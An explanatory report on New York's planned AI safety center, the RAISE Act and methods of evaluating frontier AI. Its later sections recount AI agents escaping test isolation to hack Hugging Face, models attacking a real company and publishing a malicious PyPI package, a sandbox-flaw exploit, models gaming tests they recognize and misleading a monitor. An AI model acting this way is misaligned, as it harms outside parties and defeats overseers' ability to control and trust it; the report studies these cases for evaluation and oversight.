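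Researchers have used formal verification to prove properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues did so for networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. Frontier models are harder to verify, partly because they are vastly larger and partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, whereas the rules for avoiding a collision can be written as inequalities about distance and speed. More powerful proof software would not supply that definition, so verification may be more useful at first for the software around a model, such as its sandbox. In this area, the center's co-directors have more expertise than the Binghamton faculty it has advertised.

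Binghamton is better placed to study complex autonomous systems. It has long had a research center on complex systems, in which many simple parts interact to produce behavior that is hard to predict from any one of them. Hiroki Sayama, who has led the center, wrote a widely used textbook on modeling such systems. This expertise could help with groups of AI agents, which may behave badly together even if each passes its own test. Zhang's work on robots and planning is also relevant.

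Binghamton also has a record in **hardware security and privacy**. In 2016, Dmitry Ponomarev of Binghamton and two colleagues showed how to defeat a common protection that hides where a program's parts are in a computer's memory. They exploited the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instruction will come next. Programs that share a processor can also share the predictor, so one program can learn about another by measuring small delays. On an Intel processor, the attack located the core of the operating system in about 60 milliseconds. Such leaks are a concern wherever customers share machines, and AI companies have both their models and their users' conversations to protect.

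Interpretability and alignment were among Binghamton's original pillars, but the FAQ gives little evidence of research into how large models work internally. Xi's backdoor research comes closest, but it looks for signs that a model is responding to something hidden and does not explain how the model works.

**Science and biosecurity.** Binghamton is strong in battery research, where the search for better materials is a natural use for AI. Its chemist M. Stanley Whittingham shared the 2019 Nobel Prize for work on lithium-ion batteries. In biosecurity, evaluators who judge whether a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen need to know which steps are difficult in a real laboratory. The AI researchers Binghamton has named do not work on this, so the center would probably need biologists from elsewhere.

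Binghamton can therefore contribute most on hardware and complex systems, and something on model security. It has less to offer in theory, verification and biosecurity. Even a much larger university would struggle to excel in all these fields, so a network makes sense, whatever its effect on Binghamton's efforts to attract talent.

### How many people can $30 million pay for?

The budget also suggests that the 80 will be affiliates. As an illustration, assume that a full-time researcher costs $200,000 a year, including benefits. This is a round number, not a figure from the center. Eighty full-time posts would then cost $16 million a year, and Secunda's $30 million would run out in less than two years. The gift lasts longer if each researcher gives the center only part of their time:

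| Time each of the 80 gives | Equivalent full-time posts | Cost per year | How long $30 million lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 80 | $16 million | 1.9 years |
| Half | 40 | $8 million | 3.8 years |
| One day a week | 16 | $3.2 million | 9.4 years |
| Half a day a week | 8 | $1.6 million | 18.8 years |

Spread over ten years, the gift would pay for 15 full-time posts, or slightly less than one day a week from each of the 80 researchers. Even that estimate is too high, because Binghamton University says the money also has to pay for the center's leaders and research activities. Any money spent on the 80 also couldn't go to the new people the state wants to recruit.

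The center might not pay the affiliates. Their universities already pay their salaries, and the center could offer them computing time, money for graduate students and perhaps access to models they could not otherwise study. Hell Gate reported that Hochul has promised them "the highest computing power anywhere outside the private sector". That is an exaggeration, since the US Department of Energy's laboratories have much larger supercomputers than Empire AI's $40 million Beta, but Beta is still far more than most professors can afford from their grants.

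Affiliation has advantages besides its low cost. The center can start with experienced scientists without asking them to move, and can bring in a cryptographer or a biologist for the few weeks it needs one. Tenured professors are also hard to fire, so they can criticize a company or the state with less risk to their careers.

This arrangement is less suitable for urgent work. A developer may give outside testers only a short time with a model before releasing it, and a professor who is teaching two courses cannot simply drop them. If the developer insists on confidentiality, the center may have to negotiate terms with several universities before their researchers can begin. Scientists advance by publishing new findings, but a testing center also needs people to repeat the same checks on every new model.

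The center will probably need a small full-time group to run tests and keep its methods consistent, with the affiliates contributing research and specialist advice. Fifteen people might be enough, but paying them for ten years would use up the whole gift from Secunda and the other donors. Employing all 80 full-time for that long would cost $160 million at the assumed rate, $130 million more than the gift. The state's capital money cannot cover the difference, so a staff of that size would depend on the operating support the state has promised.

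## What would New York need AI evaluators for?

New York would need AI evaluators mainly to help enforce its AI safety law, the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, large AI developers must publish how they limit catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. Someone has to judge whether the technical claims in those documents are sound. But the law does not require the state to test any model, and it does not mention the center.

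### What does the RAISE Act require?

Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in March 2026. The amendment brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The New York State Senate's amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The act applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it covers a California company that sells to New Yorkers.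 It exempts Empire AI and academic research at the state's universities.

This definition depends on computing power, not on what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power, and some leading models may already be below the threshold. The state could therefore have no documents to examine for a model worth testing.

Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, it has to describe in detail how the company:

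- decides which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and assesses whether a model has them
- reduces those risks, and reviews whether its precautions are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- uses third parties to assess the risks and the precautions
- protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft
- manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight

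A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

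The act's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrower than the term suggests. It covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

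The theft of a model's weights is therefore not reportable in itself, even though the thief could run the model without its safeguards.

Frontier developers of any size must report an incident within 72 hours of establishing that it happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for ordinary reports, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White.

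The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller developers must also report incidents but do not face these penalties.

One ground for a lawsuit is that a company did not comply with its own framework. The state is most likely to need evaluators for these cases, because a lawyer may not be able to tell whether a company ran the kind of test it promised. This ground also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

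### Who will enforce it?

One of the two offices that share the work is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). It registers large developers, receives incident reports and can write rules to implement the act. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report on frontier model safety, including any changes to the act it recommends.

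DIGIT's first full-time employee is its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who was head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, the day of the center's relaunch.

The attorney general, Letitia James, handles the lawsuits. On 17 November she announced a new AI unit to lead enforcement of the act, headed by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office. The unit was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is also meant to give technical help to other investigators in her office, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*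 (2026).

Gilman and Phillips both have legal backgrounds, so they will have to get technical knowledge from the people they hire or from outside, and the center is an obvious source. The act makes large developers pay for its administration, and the Department of Financial Services sets each developer's share. If DIGIT paid the center for advice, these fees might cover it. A company could not withdraw a compulsory fee because it disliked a finding, so the fees would threaten the center's independence less than voluntary payments would.

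The paperwork alone would not keep many evaluators busy. If ten large developers registered, which is only a guess, each would normally have to send DIGIT a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months, for a total of 40 a year. DIGIT would also have ten frameworks to read, which the companies must review annually, and a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. That might be enough work for a small team but not for 80 scientists, so most of the demand for evaluators would have to come from testing the models themselves.

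### What will the center do for DIGIT?

The center will work with DIGIT at the state's request, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University*. Its most likely task is reviewing safety frameworks. Hell Gate reported that the center's researchers will do this, but a Politico article quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026) said only that Hochul's office "hopes" they will.

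Politico's wording is safer, because the act gives the center no role. The act's sponsor introduced the amendment on 8 January, 13 days before Hochul announced the center. The center and DIGIT also seem to have no public agreement.

The amended act requires companies only to publish their frameworks, not to submit them to the state as both articles say, although DIGIT may consider a rule that they also send it a copy. The confusion may come from the original version, which required companies to give their safety protocols to the authorities, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The difference matters little to the center, since anyone can read a published framework. But companies may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe and justify what they have left out, and the missing details may be the ones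 a reviewer needs most.

The center's findings will have no legal force of their own, and it cannot fine a company or stop it from releasing a model. But the attorney general could use its work as evidence that a company had broken its framework or misled the public. DIGIT could also draw on it when writing rules or recommending changes to the act. The center's researchers can also report suspected incidents, because the reporting system is open to the public. DIGIT must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

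Advice without legal force may be easy to ignore. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and other outside groups, which contained 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, it found no public response from the company that was specific and proportionate and credited the finding. This is a demanding standard, and companies may have fixed some problems without saying so. Of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, 40 had a documented effect on government policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

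New York could do better than this because the center would have an enforcement office to report to. Whether it does depends on whether the center's findings concern something the act prohibits, since a model can be dangerous even if its developer hasn't broken the law.

### How would a case work?

Suppose that a large developer offers a new frontier model in New York in 2027.

**Registration.** The company files a statement with DIGIT listing its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renews it at least every two years. If it fails to file, DIGIT can hold a hearing and then fine it $1,000 a day. A state employee without technical training can check most of this. But if a company doesn't register because it says its model is below the computing threshold, DIGIT might need an expert to estimate how much computing the training took.

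Suppose the company's framework promises not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. A lawyer at DIGIT can check that the framework covers every topic on the act's list. Judging whether the company's tests could detect such a model requires a biologist and an experienced evaluator, and an affiliated researcher would probably advise on this. However, the act requires the company to describe its thresholds but does not say how strict they must be, so the company might still be within the law even if the researcher showed that a threshold was far too lax.

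By the time the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. An affiliated researcher could compare this summary with the framework and try to reproduce some results on the public version of the model. But most of the evidence of what the company did would be in its own records, which the attorney general is better placed than a professor to demand.

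The July 2026 Hugging Face incident that Morrisett mentioned shows how hard this stage could be. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a group of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, and had turned off the safeguards that would normally block hacking. Narayan (2026) recounts in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. They found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face.

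If this happened in 2027, OpenAI might not have to report it to New York. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. The act lists a cyberattack without human oversight as dangerous conduct, but a risk is catastrophic only if it could lead to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. The agents got around a control, but someone would have to study their records to decide whether they had deceived OpenAI. The company could also argue that the hacking took place during a test of hacking, and the state might reply that the test was not designed to provoke an escape.

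The company would be the first to judge whether an incident had occurred, since the 72 hours begin when it knows or reasonably believes that one has. If it filed a report, it would need to include only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. DIGIT's staff would then decide whether to pass the report to the attorney general. They would probably want advice from someone like Wing on whether the agents had deceived anyone. At the relaunch, she said that groups of autonomous agents call for new techniques to detect and prevent harm.

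But DIGIT might not be able to show her the report. Incident reports are exempt from New York's public records law, and the act allows DIGIT to send them to "other governmental entities". Binghamton probably qualifies because it is a state university, but Columbia and Cornell, where the two co-directors work, are private. DIGIT could perhaps hire their researchers as consultants, but the researchers would then have to keep the details confidential, which might prevent them from publishing what they learned.

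### What can the center test?

What New York would need evaluators for depends on its access to a model. The first three kinds of access in the table are to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The last is to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Access | What a tester can do | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Use the released product, with its safeguards on | The developer, through its terms of use |
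| Deeper | Turn off some safeguards, read the model's hidden reasoning or study its internal workings | The developer |
| Before release | Find a danger while the developer can still change or delay the model | The developer |
| Open weights | Run, alter and study the model on the tester's own computers | Nobody, once the weights are public |

With public access, the center could do useful work, such as finding ways to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. If an attempt failed, though, the center could not easily tell whether the model lacked the dangerous knowledge or was refusing to share it. Deeper access can help distinguish the two, which matters because someone may later find a way around the refusal. Access before release is not necessarily deeper, since a developer can give outsiders an early version with all its safeguards on.

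New York law does not require developers to grant any of this access. A developer's framework must describe how the company uses outside assessors, and its report on a new model must state how far they were involved, but neither rule entitles the center to be one of them. Under the act, however, giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a company could let the center test an unreleased model without having to publish its report early.

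Empire AI's supercomputer helps most with open-weight models. The center could use Beta to run a large model thousands of times, retrain it to remove its safeguards and examine what happens inside it, without asking the developer. It could also publish its methods in enough detail for others to repeat its experiments. These models are worth testing for their own sake, because a developer cannot recall one after people have downloaded it.

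Beta, the computer in Buffalo, cannot give the center a closed model's weights, but it could still help by generating test questions or analyzing the model's answers. The best open-weight models tend to trail the best closed ones, so the center could have the fullest access to models that are not the most capable. To test the best closed models thoroughly, it will need the companies' cooperation or a change in the law.

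The state may want other tests as well. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler. If New York required one, someone would need to check that it worked on a model running in several data centers at once, which would also require access to the company's systems.

### What is the federal government doing?

The federal government already has some of the access that New York lacks. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to the top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is less voluntary than it sounds. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on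 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

New York cannot apply comparable pressure, because it cannot control exports and its largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million. But the federal work is secretive. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

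AI companies will also have private auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027. The auditors may see far more of a company's records than the center will, but they will have a reason to be lenient if they want to keep the company as a client.

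Hochul said in November that New York was leading "while the federal government fails to act". That was an exaggeration by then. The federal government has acted, but through executive orders and voluntary commitments, which a president can change quickly, while New York has passed a law.

### Could Washington override New York's law?

The federal government is trying to block state AI laws, but the RAISE Act is still due to take effect on 1 January. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. As IAPP explains, the order works through cuts to federal broadband funding and lawsuits by the Justice Department, with a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. StateScoop overstates the order when it describes it as banning states from enforcing their AI laws, since a president cannot repeal a state law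 by executive order. Neither StateScoop nor EconoTimes, both writing in mid-November, mentioned a federal lawsuit against the RAISE Act.

Congress has more power to override it. In June a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the Great American AI Act, which would override state AI laws and authorize $100 million a year for a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By mid-November nobody had formally introduced the draft. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and any new law would normally need Trump's signature.

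If Congress overrode the RAISE Act, New York would lose its main legal use for evaluators, but not necessarily the center. A state university does not need authority from the act to study a model, and the center could still publish its results. However, companies would have less reason to cooperate with the center, and DIGIT would have much less to ask it about.

### Does New York need its own evaluators?

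The White House opposes separate state rules because it says a "patchwork" of conflicting laws would slow American companies down. This argument applies less to testing than to regulation, since a study by a Binghamton professor does not require a company to change its product. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final RAISE Act because it largely matched California's law.

A more serious objection is that a state team would duplicate other teams' work. Experienced evaluators are scarce, and a company preparing a release may not have time to help several teams run similar tests. The federal government is better placed to test for the most dangerous capabilities because it can use classified knowledge about weapons and get models before the public does. A state team that repeated those tests later, with less access, would probably learn less.

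Some repetition is useful, though, because evaluation methods are still immature and two teams can reach different conclusions about the same model. If only one of them can publish its results, the public benefits from having both teams. Federal priorities can also change with a new president or during a president's term.

The best argument for New York having its own evaluators is that some of the work is specific to the state. Federal testers might establish that a model is dangerous, but it is not their job to determine whether its developer has broken a promise enforceable under state law. If DIGIT and the attorney general cannot determine that themselves, they will have to rely on the company's account or hire someone who can. This justifies a modest group of evaluators who know the companies' frameworks well, but not a copy of the federal testing program.

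The act already allows some sharing of work. If federal rules on reporting incidents become at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can accept compliance with the federal rules instead, as long as the company sends New York a copy of each report. Narayan suggests that states could also share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. California would be a natural partner, because its governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered officials in September to speed up a system of independent safety audits. If the two states shared their evaluators' findings, they could avoid repeating each other's work, although the companies would still decide how much each state could see.

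## What must a person know to evaluate an advanced AI system?

An evaluator must be able to design an experiment, run it safely and work out how much the result proves. Testing for a dangerous ability also requires specialist knowledge, such as how a biology laboratory works or how hackers break into a network. Few people know all of this, so evaluators usually work in teams.

The steps of an evaluation are similar for most risks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes them in order for testers outside the AI companies. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and Britain. The guide covers only tests that software can grade, and leaves out tests of AI agents and experiments with human users, which are harder to run.

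Suppose an evaluator has to check the developer's promise, from the earlier example, not to release a model that could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon.

### Turning a risk into tasks

An evaluator must decide who the novice is, what kind of weapon is involved and how far the novice could get without the model before measuring whether the model would "substantially help". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, sets out two thresholds. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold, so the same model can pass or fail depending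 on how the evaluator defines the risk.

The evaluator must next find tasks that measure the ability in question rather than something easier to test. Multiple-choice questions about virology show what a model knows, but a novice with a knowledgeable assistant may still fail in the laboratory. Because software can grade multiple-choice answers easily, evaluators are tempted to test knowledge and report the score as a measure of danger.

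The tasks also have to be hard enough to separate the leading models. If every model scores 98%, the test no longer does that. Evaluators can't rely on question writers to judge difficulty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, analyzes the results of 22 leading models on several tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

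The test questions may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a high score may only reflect memorized answers. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk. A voluntary NIST testing program does this by giving models "blind data", beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026).

### Getting the best out of the model

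A model can do badly on a test because the instructions were unclear or because it had too little time to reason, and the evaluator may then underestimate how dangerous the model is. Evaluators therefore try different instructions and settings to get the model's best performance, a practice they call elicitation.

One of the most common and serious mistakes is to make these adjustments using the same questions that produce the final score. The adjustments may then suit only those questions. The international network's guide suggests using a handful of questions for first experiments and 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and keeping 20–30% unseen until the end. These shares are only a rule of thumb, but an evaluator who followed them would need between about 1,300 and 2,000 questions in all to score a model on 400 unseen ones.

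The number of attempts matters too. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A company that wants a reliable assistant should look at the 20% figure, while someone assessing a weapon risk may care more about the 89%, provided that the attacker could recognize the right answer among the wrong ones.

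The evaluator also has to decide whether to turn off the model's safeguards. Turning them off gives a better measure of what the model can do, while leaving them on gives a better measure of the product the public will use. Either choice can be right, but a report that omits the choice is almost impossible to interpret.

### Keeping the test isolated

During a test, an AI agent with its safeguards off can do a great deal of harm if it is trying to hack a real computer, while a model that only answers questions about biology can do little.

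Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 search of 141,006 test runs for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet when they should not have. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the exercises.

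In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it.

Nobody noticed the incidents when they happened. In August Anthropic found a fourth, which dated from January. Its first search had missed the transcripts because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. It found no other cases as serious.

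Anthropic wrote that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs during them, could have exposed the problem sooner. It also thought the models would probably have stayed off the internet if their instructions had stated which systems they could attack. A careful tester would try to reach the internet from inside the test environment instead of taking a partner's word that the connection is closed.

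Working out why the models behaved as they did was harder. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, since the models had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind. Its researchers had restarted the models from different points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, acted much the same when given stronger hints that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and biased in how they read the evidence, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

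Evaluators cannot always disconnect the network, because some tests are realistic only with internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given Mythos 5 this access when the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Disconnecting the network is also not always enough. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a previously unknown software flaw, and in an outside test Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to see.

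The agent-containment research that Morrisett described in Hell Gate could help most with such flaws. Preventing a mistake like Anthropic's instead requires checklists, clear agreements with partners and someone whose job is to look for open connections.

### Grading the answers

Software can check a multiple-choice answer, but grading a long answer about laboratory technique takes judgment. Human graders are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have another AI model grade the answers using written criteria. They then need to compare a sample of its grades with human experts' grades for the same answers.

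Small errors by the grader matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. If the grader catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the 990 harmless ones, it will flag about 29 answers in total. That is nearly three times the true number of dangerous answers, and about two-thirds of the flags will be false alarms.

The model under test can also mislead the grader. When Anthropic ran one of its new AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed the attack because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated.

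Evaluators therefore have to read transcripts themselves, particularly those of failed or strange runs. A run scored as a failure may be a refusal or a formatting error, and one scored as a success may involve cheating, such as finding the answers online or deleting a check that the model's code could not pass. Automated scans can narrow down what a person has to read, but someone has to check the scans.

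### How much does a score prove?

Suppose the model gets 80% of 400 unseen questions right. If the questions are independent, the formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from chance:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 76% to 84%. The evaluator would need four times as many questions to halve its width.

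This interval is for the model's accuracy on all questions of the same kind. The uncertainty about its accuracy on these 400 alone is smaller, because it comes only from variation in the model's answers when a question is repeated. NIST recommends that evaluators state which accuracy they are reporting. For a weapon risk, the relevant one is nearly always accuracy on all questions of that kind, since an attacker won't choose questions from the test.

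Now suppose a newer model gets 84% on the same questions. If the evaluator treats the two scores as unrelated, the difference is 4 points, plus or minus 5.3, and could easily be chance. But many of the same questions were probably hard for both models. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces the margin to about 3.8 points, just enough to conclude that the newer model is better. With the same data, an evaluator who didn't know this method could miss an increase in a dangerous ability.

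**When nothing goes wrong.** Safety tests often look for rare failures, and here the usual formula breaks down. If a model behaves well in all 300 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain that it never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this type of formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, on which the formula depends.)

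A better method is to calculate the highest failure rate that is still plausible after 300 runs without a failure. If the model fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/n. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even that rate would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses.

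Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, but test writers often ask several questions about the same passage or write many versions of one scenario. A single error in interpreting the passage or scenario may cause the model to get all of those questions wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is how strongly the results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, applies this formula to AI. If the 400 questions come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. The test is then worth only about 108 independent questions, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to about 7.5. In one reading test with 9,622 questions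 about 588 passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

The effect on estimates of rare failures can be worse. If the 300 clean runs were ten versions each of 30 scenarios, and all versions of a scenario always had the same result, the evaluator would have only 30 independent observations. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 9.5%, not 1%.

Repeating the same questions helps only a little. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model's score can change between two runs by more than the reported gap between two models, as *evalci* (2026) points out. Repetition averages out this randomness but doesn't make the choice of questions more representative. In an example from Miller, asking each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no amount of repetition can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

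### What do specialists add?

Even a precise score on written questions would not show whether a novice could do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a real laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The study recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, which lacked some of their usual safeguards. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, each person worked without human guidance on five tasks that resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

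The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), and the difference was not significant. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), although this could also have been chance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

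The trial therefore did not rule out that AI helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial could detect only very large effects. Even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the central tasks, a trial like this would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference.

Biologists were essential to the design because they had to choose tasks that matched the real difficulties, decide what counted as success and find a safe substitute for a dangerous virus. But their expertise did not make them good at predicting the results. Novices found growing cells easier than the biologists had expected, and the other two central tasks much harder. A small pilot had not revealed this, so a larger one might have been worthwhile.

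The trial also helps explain why a model that scores well on a written test may not be much help in a laboratory. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect details for one of the central tasks, and participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

The results are already old. The trial ended in August 2025, and a year later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. An evaluator could reuse the trial's design but should not use its result to declare a current model safe.

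### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, rather than only about the task. If the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming".

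Evaluators can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if it recognizes their tests. Suppose that a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, evaluators will see a failure rate of 5%. If it recognizes 90% of them, they will see a rate of 1%. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

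After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra may be better behaved, but it may also have recognized some of the tests. OpenAI cautions in its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

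Reading what a model writes is not enough to detect whether it suspects a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic found signs that the model suspected a test. Such signs appeared in 7.6% of individual turns, but the model's text revealed the suspicion in only 1.1%, so a tester without access to the model's internals would have missed most of them.

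Sometimes the problem is bad enough that the developer discards the result. In October 2025, Anthropic did not report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail, because the model had clearly recognized them as tests. The company added that the set consisted of many similar versions of just three scenarios (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A model can also look worse when it recognizes a test. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, two newer models took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The experiment cannot show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or would have described it as simulated too, as Mythos 5 had.

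### Writing the report

An evaluator should report a test in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and should warn readers against conclusions that the evidence does not support. The report should include the exact model version and settings, whether safeguards were on, how the evaluator graded the answers, the number of independent questions and the uncertainty of the score. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) treats analysis and reporting as one of three main stages of an evaluation, alongside choosing a test and running it.

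Evaluators also have to be willing to report that a test did not work. In a test of whether an AI agent could run a campaign to manipulate public opinion, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. This was reasonable, but a company has an interest in calling an alarming result inconclusive, which is a good reason to have an outsider check it.

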